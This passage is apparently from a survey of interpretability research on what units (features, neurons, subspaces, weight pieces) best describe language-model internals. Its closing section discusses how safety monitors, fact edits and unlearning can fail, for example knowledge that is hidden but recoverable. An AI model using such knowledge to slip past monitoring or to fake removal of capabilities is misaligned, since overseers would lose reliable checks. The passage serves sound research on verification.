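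Two circuits made of such features could therefore fail to overlap even if they came from the same task and model. Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary would reveal the problem, as would comparing the subspaces the circuits span.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. The full activation is

h = ĥ + ε

where ε is the error, the part that no combination of features captured. It can be large, as it was in Li and Subramani's experiment. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the activity of one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

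If an experimenter ablates features but leaves the reconstruction error in place, the network may still perform a task because the information the task needs is in the error. Marks and colleagues therefore allowed the error to be a node in the circuit. This is better than ignoring it, but it puts one very large unit among many small ones, since the error can point in any direction in the layer. Suppose two circuits each have 100 features plus the error node, and share only the error node. Their overlap, measured as shared nodes divided by all distinct nodes, is 1/201, or about 0.005. This makes the circuits look almost completely separate, which is badly misleading if most of what both tasks need is in the error.

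### Measuring neurons in a better place

Neurons have no error term, because together they determine an MLP block's output exactly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the supposed drawback of neurons, that circuits need too many of them, came from where researchers had measured them.

The last matrix in an MLP block, the down-projection, maps the activations of the hidden neurons to a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons with features used the coordinates of that output, which are not a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons, which do form a privileged basis.

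One experiment looked at subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. In "The secretaries near the cars," for example, the verb has to agree with "secretaries." Circuits were searched for on 300 pairs of sentences per template and tested on 40 others. With hidden neurons as the units, circuits were about 100 times smaller than with output coordinates, even though each block has more hidden neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096).

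The method for scoring neurons mattered too. With integrated gradients, the approach behind EAP-IG, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough, fewer than one in 2,000. Keeping only these neurons active and holding the rest at their average activations preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating the 200 removed almost all of it. By this measure, neurons were as sparse as SAE features.

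This result weakens one of the main arguments for preferring features, but it provides little evidence about modularity, because the researchers didn't test whether ablating the 200 neurons leaves unrelated abilities intact. It also affects how to interpret Hanna and colleagues' comparison of formal and functional tasks, which defined neurons as output coordinates. Using hidden neurons might have revealed a clearer or different division between the tasks.

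A second experiment comes closer to testing for separate parts. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Among 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including a "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

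These results resemble a double dissociation, but between steps rather than tasks. One intervention changes which state the model represents and preserves the step from state to capital, while the other changes that step and preserves the state. The evidence is thin, because the researchers chose the groups of neurons by reading descriptions of them, and the Texas result comes from one question.

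### Lobes of features

Features could also be the raw material for modules instead of being modules themselves. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for large groups of features that fire together, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in a middle layer fired in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they then calculated

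φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓ n₀ₓ nₓ₁ nₓ₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fired, n₀₀ the number in which neither did, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one did. The terms under the root are the numbers of blocks in which each feature fired or did not fire. If two features each fire in 10 of 100 blocks and fire together in 5, φ is 0.44. If they fire together in only one, the number expected by chance, φ is 0.

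Spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues applied to weights, then sorted the features into groups. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

None of this used the features' directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They clustered the features again, this time by direction, and measured how well the two sets of groups agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features left out of training, it did 74 standard deviations better than a classifier given random directions.

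Chance clearly can't explain the relationship, but the huge numbers don't show that it is strong. With 16,000 features, even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. The researcher sets the number of lobes in the clustering method, so that number isn't a finding.

The dictionary may also have affected the geometry. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that some SAE designs push features active at the same moment toward right angles, while others let them overlap. This particular effect would tend to hide lobes rather than create them, but it means the angles between features partly reflect the SAE. Training several kinds of SAE on the same layer would show whether the lobes depend on the SAE design.

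Even if they do, the lobes are modules only in the sense of selectivity. Li and colleagues didn't ablate the code lobe to test whether the model would lose its ability to write code but keep its English. They also ask whether single features are the most natural unit, since groups of features can be interpreted in their own right.

### Curved surfaces

Bhalla and colleagues propose another way to group features. Many concepts, such as temperatures, years and colors, vary continuously, and in Llama 3.1 8B their representations lie along curved surfaces, or manifolds. Days of the week, for example, are positions on a loop. Moving the model's activity along the path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" gradually changed its predictions from one day to the other, so the shape affects what the model does.

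An SAE can represent such a surface compactly, with a few features that span the subspace containing it, or cover it with many narrow features, like tiles. Bhalla and colleagues tested which happens by training SAEs with 512 features on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs came closest to the compact solution when about four features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, the surfaces were split among unrelated groups of features, and when more could be, many redundant features fired for each point. The number of features allowed to be active, which researchers usually choose to get a good reconstruction, therefore also determines the kind of unit they find.

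All the SAEs the researchers trained on Llama fell between the two solutions. Reconstructing a surface took many more features than the surface has dimensions, and most features covered only part of it. This would help explain why the learned features depend on the random seed, since there are many equally good ways to tile a surface.

If a surface is the real unit, the features that tile it belong together even though they rarely fire together. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, which assigns each pattern of active and silent features a probability

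p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is inactive. h_i accounts for how often the feature fires on its own, and J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. Features for Monday and Tuesday would have a strongly negative J, and the method treats that as a sign that they are related.

The method correctly grouped nine features, three each for colors, days and temperatures, but grouping them by direction failed. Direction did predict the group in the lobes, which contain thousands of features that share a broad topic. Direction may be informative only at that larger scale, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict.

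The surface is a much coarser unit than its tiles. If it is the unit, the tasks about Tuesday and Wednesday would share it completely, which seems right if the model handles all days with one mechanism. Bhalla and colleagues showed that the surfaces influence the output, but they didn't test whether ablating one surface affects tasks that depend on another.

### Words bound to positions

A list of active features can also miss how the parts of an input fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a sum of one vector per word would be identical for both. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that language models solve this by multiplying a vector for each word, the filler, by a vector for its position, the role:

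h = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Without the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). The matrix W then stretches and rotates this vector, so in a real model no single coordinate holds a word.

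McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they then replaced the model's own vectors for the variable part of the input with vectors calculated from the equation. On every task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

They could also edit one product at a time. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists," they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90%.

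A dictionary could reproduce this with a separate feature for every combination of word and position. One of the researchers' experiments used 300 nouns and 12 positions, so the dictionary would need 3,600 features instead of 312 vectors. The researchers tested whether models combine word and position systematically by leaving some combinations out when fitting the equation. The equation still predicted the missing combinations far better than chance in most cases, which a list of unrelated features couldn't do.

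This is strong evidence that a word's content and position can be changed independently, but it doesn't show that the products are the only correct unit. The researchers had to specify the set of positions in advance, and a more detailed set than the model uses can fit just as well. They also fitted a separate equation for each task, so the results don't show whether different tasks share roles and fillers.

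### Parts of the weights

Features, surfaces and products all describe a network's activity. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights that produce it. An early version gave every part its own full-sized copy of all the model's matrices, which was very expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these copies with much simpler pieces, writing each weight matrix as

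W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and adds that much of another direction, u, to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a new version to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a 67-million-parameter language model. Alongside the pieces, they trained a network that estimates which pieces are necessary for each token. Training favors using as few pieces as possible. It also requires that the unnecessary ones can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage.

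That requirement is stricter than one that only covers removing them all at once. If one piece adds 5 to the right answer and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as necessary. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use across the model, of which an average of 205 are necessary for each token.

The same requirement discourages splitting. Suppose that seven pieces, one for each day of the week, replaced a mechanism that copies any position on the circle. An SAE can keep the Wednesday feature inactive on Tuesday. But a piece of a weight matrix responds to any input that points partly in its direction, and Tuesday's vector lies 62% along Wednesday's. Together, the seven pieces would produce an output 3.5 times too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and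 7,000, by a slightly different count. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

This is the best evidence so far that a learned unit doesn't have to depend on the size of the list. The pieces still leave a lot out, as the table shows. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to predict text as well as the pieces allow.

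| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces present | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unnecessary pieces removed | 2.94 | 12% |

A long enough search can also find combinations of pieces that badly damage the output. After 20 steps of searching, the output was still partly sensible, but after 160 it bore little relation to the original. Individual circuits can also pass one test and fail another. A circuit of 14 pieces correctly closed an angle bracket when the other pieces were absent, but failed completely when an adversary could restore some of them.

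Attention heads were poor boundaries between mechanisms in this model. Several heads in one layer attend to the most recent tokens, and a single pair of pieces, spread across those heads, produces much of this behavior. Removing the pair's contribution removed the behavior from all of them. Ablating one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism and would damage whatever else that head does.

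Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked with limited effects on other text, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples balanced success and side effects better. They admit they picked an easy case. They also assume that networks don't use all of their mechanisms on every input, and their training procedure rewards decompositions that fit this assumption. The small number of pieces per token is therefore weaker evidence of modularity than the emoticon edit, which tested whether one behavior could change without the others changing.

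It is unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so inadequate tuning might explain some of the low score.

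Their alternative, which they also applied to Qwen-3-8B, scored 62% on the same test. It pairs each piece of the matrix with an SAE-like feature, and the piece is active only when that feature is. This makes the pieces easier to interpret but brings back a fixed number of features and a fixed level of sparsity. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects. That requirement had kept the pieces from splitting in the smaller model.

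## Is there a correct unit?

Neurons, attention heads, dictionary features, curved surfaces and pieces of weight matrices have all had some success as units, but none has performed best in every test. Researchers may not have found the right unit yet, or there may be no unit that is right for every purpose.

Realists about units think that a network has true parts, and that other ways of dividing it are approximations or mistakes. *Parasite Features* leans toward this view. It requires a faithful feature to reflect how the model reaches its answer, and it shows that a unit can pass a demanding test without meeting this requirement. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on two-digit sums such as 27 + 64, where the ones digits add to more than 9 and a 1 must be carried. They found a direction in one layer that seemed to record whether there was a carry. When they replaced its value with the value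 from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11, the answer could change from 91 to 81, as expected.

But the model hardly used this direction. Deleting the whole two-dimensional subspace that contains it reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The apparent carry variable combined a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of sum with an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the deletion, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

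Pluralists think that several units are equally real and suit different questions. A biologist needs organs for some questions and cells for others, and neither is a less accurate version of the other. The survey by Mueller and colleagues comes close to this view. They say the best mediator, their word for a unit of causal analysis, depends on the researcher's goal. The table summarizes their advice.

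| Goal | Suggested unit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behavior without a prior hypothesis | Fine-grained directions, such as dictionary features | Someone has to interpret them, and they may not be faithful to the model |
| Test a hypothesis about a mechanism | Subspaces | The researcher has to guess the mechanism first |
| Find where something happens | Neurons, sets of neurons or whole layers | Knowing the location doesn't explain the mechanism |

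This advice doesn't require any of the units to be real, so pragmatists could accept it too. They judge a unit only by the predictions and interventions it supports. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend a version of this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They point out that researchers almost never want to explain one fixed list of behaviors. Researchers want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a good explanation helps them predict this.

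The carry experiment is less of a problem for pragmatists than it seems, because they can reject the unit for a failed prediction without appealing to true parts. If the direction were the model's carry variable, deleting it should have ruined many sums, and it didn't. The experiment does show that pragmatists need to test more than one kind of prediction.

Many researchers choose a unit without defending it. *Position* (2026) argues that they should disclose such choices as assumptions. One of its examples is a study that ablated single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL and took for granted that these were the right causal units.

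### Parts that the architecture provides

A realist could start with the parts that the architecture singles out. In a transformer, these include the attention heads and the MLP neurons, which form a privileged basis, but not the coordinates of the residual stream. This criterion has the advantage that the parts exist before anyone chooses a task or trains a dictionary.

However, the architecture only determines which operations are available, and training determines how the network uses them. The neurons in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks also form a privileged basis, yet only subspaces gave a clear double dissociation. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues say that, for practical purposes, each attention head in a layer is an independent operation, but Bushnaq and colleagues found a single mechanism spread across several heads.

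### Strong ties within, weak ties between

Another criterion depends only on how strongly the parts interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those within them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, while differences between rooms last for days.

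Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. Every cubicle exchanges heat at a rate of 100 with the other cubicle in its room, and at a rate of 1 with one cubicle next door. The temperature difference between two cubicles in a room then shrinks at a rate of about 200, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of 2. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the other. In the long run, only the other room's average temperature affects it, so one thermometer per room is enough.

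The cubicle is therefore the better unit for the first few hours, and the room is better for the following days. This fits pluralism well, because the same equations justify both units.

The result also depends on the maximum strength allowed for interactions between parts, a threshold Simon calls epsilon. In chemistry, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules. Covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10, so in a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any threshold between 10 and 80 gives the same molecules. Without a gap like this, the parts depend on the threshold chosen.

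Ordinary transformers show little sign of such a gap. The four clusters that Golechha and colleagues found in Pythia-70m were no denser than chance, so by this criterion the model has no parts at that scale. The clusters that they created with a training penalty would meet the criterion. But a similar penalty didn't give the blocks of a Gemma model separate functions, so units can be nearly decomposable without having separate functions.

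The analogy with heat also fails. Heat flows back and forth until temperatures settle, while a token's vector passes through each layer once, so a single pass through a transformer has no long run. Every component is also connected to the residual stream. Simon faced a milder version of this problem in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. He treated consumption as an exception, but in a transformer the exception would cover the entire model.

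Parts can also belong to several systems at once. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about Simon's theory, gives the example of business lobby groups, which influence both government policy and company strategy without being contained in either. Attention heads used for many tasks are similar, because they don't fit inside any one task's module.

### Matching parts to an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network uses. The network implements the algorithm if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. Geiger and colleagues write this as

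τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The map ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the change and running the changed algorithm.

They illustrate this with a small network that compares two pairs of symbols. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it answers "yes" if the two variables are equal. With inputs of 0 or 1, the network's first hidden layer computes

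h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the second pair matches, h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. So the variable for the second pair corresponds to whether h₃ and h₄ are equal.

Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1, 0). Only the first pair matches, so the network outputs "no," with h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0. If we replace both values with those from a run on (1, 1, 1, 1), they become 0 and the network outputs "yes," as the algorithm does when its second variable changes to "match." Replacing h₄ alone does nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Replacing h₃ alone works here but fails for the input (1, 1, 0, 1), where h₄ is the active neuron. The pair of neurons is therefore the unit that corresponds to the variable.

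In a network trained to do this kind of task, researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the variables, but after a rotation they found subspaces that did. In a transformer, causal abstraction selects whichever neurons or directions match the algorithm being tested, so a researcher testing a different algorithm could end up with different units in the same model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. The researcher also has to assign each variable its own block of the network.

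### When every network matches every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, which is a serious problem for this criterion. Suppose that every input produces a different activation. The activation then identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it what the algorithm would do and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The match looks perfect even if the network works in a completely different way.

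The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that some activation in each layer can produce each answer, and that the network solves the task. In experiments, the matching worked even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues used IOI sentences, where the model has to name the recipient, and an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. Using a neural network as the map, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

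One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the theory that networks store information along directions. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps matched their largest model well only as the model learned the task, as they should. But the false carry variable came from a linear map, a rotation plus some stretching in two dimensions, so this restriction isn't enough. *Parasite Features* proves that rotations alone can produce such false variables, though only under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't magnify anything, which rules out some of the more extreme cases but still allows more than one way to match a network to an algorithm.

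Geiger and colleagues give a different reply. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, but only in a minimal sense that may explain very little. To explain the network's behavior, the match also has to hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training, and it did badly, so that match would have failed this requirement.

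Geiger and colleagues are also reassured by how hard these maps were to learn, but they overstate their case. In a task much like the one with two pairs of symbols, Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect maps for two of three algorithms and failed only on the third. Testing on new kinds of input is a better safeguard than hoping false matches will be hard to find. It also suits pragmatists, who judge a unit by what it lets us predict.

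### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013 that some systems have a scale at which causes determine their effects most strongly, and that this scale can be coarser than the finest one available. Their measure is effective information:

EI = (1/n) Σ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The experimenter puts the system into each of its n states in turn. pᵢ is the set of probabilities of the next states after state i, and p̄ is the average of pᵢ over all starting states. D is a standard measure, in bits, of how much two sets of probabilities differ. EI is high if different causes have clearly different effects.

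Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it stays at D. Averaged over the four starting states, all four next states are equally likely. The next-state probabilities from D differ from this average by 2 bits, and those from A, B and C each differ by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The EI is the mean of these differences, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits. Merging A, B and C into one state leaves two states that never change, which raises the EI to 1 bit. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) explains that the original theory would select the merged description because it has the largest gain in EI.

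In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel uses this idea to explain why scientists study the world at so many scales. He argues that they unwittingly look for models that use a large share of a system's capacity for cause and effect, and that the most detailed model often doesn't.

Hoel also discusses the objection that the experimenter creates the effect by choosing how often to set each state. In the example, D gets a quarter of the trials in the fine description and half in the merged one. If we keep the four states but give D half of the trials and A, B and C a sixth each, the fine description also reaches 1 bit, and the advantage of merging disappears. Hoel replies that a system's natural inputs can determine the right frequencies. For a language model, those inputs would be text, so the best unit might differ between computer code and novels.

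Other criticisms concern the measure itself. *Causal Emergence 2.0* acknowledges that relying on EI was a weakness of the original theory and that EI underestimates emergence. Its revised theory moves toward pluralism by dividing the causal contribution among several scales instead of picking one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the phenomenon also appears with measures other than EI. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes an alternative by Fernando Rosas and colleagues that doesn't depend on how anyone groups the fine-grained states.

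It is hard to say what the original measure would select in a transformer. The layers are deterministic, so merging states can't raise the score by averaging out randomness, but it could raise the score if many states have the same effect. For example, if A, B and C always led to A, the fine and merged descriptions would again score 0.81 and 1. But nobody can set every state of a transformer in turn, let alone compare every way of grouping them. Even if each of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 stream coordinates could take only two values, a single token's vector would have about 10⁶⁹³ possible states.

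### Agreement between independent methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we have good reason to think something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways. He called this robustness. A table is robust because we can see it, touch it and measure it, and one mistake is unlikely to explain all three results.

Neuroscientists often rely on this kind of agreement, but it is rarely complete. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, describe how researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque brain. Researchers could identify only a minority of these areas by cell structure, about half by how each area maps the visual field, and nearly all by their connections to other areas. By Wimsatt's standard, some of these areas are better established than others.

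The same is true of the features in a transformer. If we chose units by robustness, we would keep the features that reappeared in nearly all of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries and replace the unstable ones with the subspaces they span together. Circuits made of components are less robust, because Li and Subramani's two attribution methods mostly disagreed about which components belong to a task.

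The methods also have to be independent, and in interpretability they often aren't. Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds share a training objective, and both of Li and Subramani's methods rely on gradients. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an fMRI study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to photographs of people. It warns that many interpretability methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights. If two methods both find structure in a random network, their agreement about a trained one is weak evidence. Agreement between an ablation and a method that only observes activity would be more convincing, because the two can go wrong for different reasons.

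### One task, many circuits

Some disagreements about units may come from comparing things at different levels of detail. Bechtel and Mundale made this argument about the philosopher Hilary Putnam's claim that different brain states can produce the same mental state. A human and an octopus can both be hungry, for example, even though their brains are very different.

Bechtel and Mundale reply that this comparison uses a coarse grain for the mind and a fine grain for the brain. "Hunger" covers anything that makes an animal look for food, while a detailed description of the brain separates even closely related species. If we describe hunger in more detail, including which foods the animal wants and how it looks for them, human and octopus hunger differ too. If we describe the brain more coarsely, as neuroscientists do when they identify the same area in several species, many of the neural differences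 disappear. The right grain depends on why someone is making the comparison, and the abstract of their longer paper, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), adds that claims like Putnam's ignore the purposes for which scientists classify mental and brain states.

The idea that each task has one circuit can involve the same mismatch. "Addition" and "naming the recipient" are coarse labels, while a list of neurons is a very fine description. Suppose a task has four equally common variants, each using its own 50 neurons. Li and Subramani's circuits contain only units that matter for at least half of a task's examples. Each of the 200 neurons matters for only a quarter of the examples, so the task's circuit would be empty. If the researcher treated the variants as four tasks, each would have a perfectly consistent circuit of 50 neurons. If all 200 neurons were in the same few MLP blocks, a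 circuit made of blocks would be perfectly consistent for the whole task.

This could explain part of Li and Subramani's result that components recur across examples of a task while most neurons don't. Franco and colleagues found two groups of circuits in GPT-2 Small, which is some direct evidence of such variants.

A weakness of this argument is that nobody has a common scale for comparing the grain of "hunger" with that of a brain area, or the grain of "addition" with that of a neuron. *What is “the grain problem”?* accepts that vision, color vision and trichromatic vision are increasingly fine psychological categories, but asks what the matching series would be for biological parts. Without a common scale, a researcher could keep adjusting both descriptions until they match and then declare the grains equal. In the extreme case, the researcher could treat every prompt as its own task with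 its own circuit. This is always possible, but it gives no prediction about the next prompt.

With language models, researchers can get around this problem by testing whether the circuit for one variant works on another, as Rai and colleagues did. If the circuits transfer in both directions, a single label seems reasonable. If neither transfers, there is good reason to treat the variants as separate tasks. Most of their pairs transferred in only one direction, and it is still unclear whether those variants should share a label.

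## Which unit should a safety argument rest on?

Pragmatists judge a unit by the predictions and interventions it supports, and AI safety requires many demanding ones. A company arguing that a language model is safe to release can make at least four kinds of claim about its internal workings, and a unit that supports one kind can be useless for another.

| Claim | Unit that helps | Error from a wrong unit | Test that would expose it |
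|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects a dangerous state | A direction in the full activity | The unit leaves out part of the signal | New kinds of input, including harmless look-alikes |
| An edit removes a fact or ability and spares the rest | The weights or subspace that hold it | The edit hides the fact or damages others | Attempts to recover the fact, and tests of related abilities |
| Nothing else in the model produces the behavior | No small unit, only the whole model | A second route goes unnoticed | Remove the known route and search for the behavior |
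| A mechanism found in tests governs new inputs | A unit that keeps its role across variants | One of several mechanisms looks like the only one | Predict an intervention's effect on new inputs, then run it |

A monitor only has to be right about the model's state, so it can use a signal that has no effect on the output. An edit has to change something the output depends on. A claim that nothing else produces a behavior is even harder to support, because it covers every part of the model, including parts nobody has examined.

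### Finding a fact and changing it

Two papers from 2022 popularized the idea that researchers should find out where a model stores a fact before they change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues used layers as the unit. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a fact that the model gets right, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The researcher adds random noise to the model's vectors for "Space Needle," which ruins the answer, and then runs the noisy prompt again with the original activity restored in one place. The effect of that place is

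effect = p(right answer | noise, restored activity) − p(right answer | noise)

In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a few layers raised it to 0.5, those layers would have recovered 0.499/0.922, or 54%, of what the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in the early and middle MLP blocks. Their method, ROME, replaces a fact by editing a single matrix in one of these blocks. Damai Dai and colleagues used a much smaller unit, identifying "knowledge neurons" for particular facts. They showed that raising or lowering these neurons' activations made a model express the fact more or less strongly.

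If editing elsewhere would have worked just as well, the successful edits at the suggested locations in both papers are weak evidence that locating a fact tells you where to edit it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, gets right. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers. An edit's score was the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a given layer should score higher for facts with a large tracing effect there.

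The tracing effect was a poor predictor of the score. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%.

These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they appear. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. However, the conclusion held for several other editing methods and measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar facts unchanged.

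Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that were more like tracing: erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success in the noisy-prompt task, but even there they explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose several early layers together add 5 to the score for "Seattle," and an edit makes a later layer add 9 to the score for "Rome." The model now answers "Rome," even though the early layers still add 5 to the score for "Seattle." Tracing can therefore locate the information correctly and still be a poor guide to where an edit will work.

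The score measures only what the model outputs. This hardly matters when someone is correcting an outdated fact, but it matters a lot when a company claims to have removed dangerous knowledge.

Smaller units don't make removal easy either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still make sense of them. But one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for questions about both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Deleting this neuron to remove knowledge about the program would weaken the answer about the Gospel, and other neurons would probably still supply the program's name.

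Li and Subramani similarly warn about methods that edit whole matrices, because the same matrices support many tasks. They say their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space.

### Hidden or removed?

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget specific material without retraining it from scratch. Many first locate the part of the model that holds the material and then change only that part. *SIMU* (2025) sorts these methods by their unit, which can be a layer, a set of weights or a set of neurons. It notes that most of the experiments used older models like BERT, not models that generate text.

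*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed choosing which components to edit by their role in the mechanism. A model that answers a question about an athlete's sport must look up the sport and then turn the result into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output can easily pick out the second step. The paper reported that editing the components that do the lookup made unlearning more robust. This makes sense, because blocking the second step leaves the fact available to any other route.

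Such methods are hard to judge because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one locating method against another only shows whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location themselves. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from an existing dataset and divided the people into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. They then continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so that text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

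The task was to forget three of the groups and keep the other three. Judged only by the models' answers, the best existing methods did well, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the right location, it erased the details and made them much harder to recover.

This need not conflict with the finding that location hardly matters for editing, because the studies measured different things. An edit almost anywhere in the model can change the answer, but making the old answer hard to recover appears to require changing the weights that store it.

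The experiment also shows how the unit can decide whether a network looks modular. The six groups have no weights in common, so their overlap measured by weights is 0. But the weights are scattered at random, so a neuron with 2,000 incoming weights would have about 100 from each group. All six groups would therefore share every neuron, and their overlap measured by neurons would be 1.

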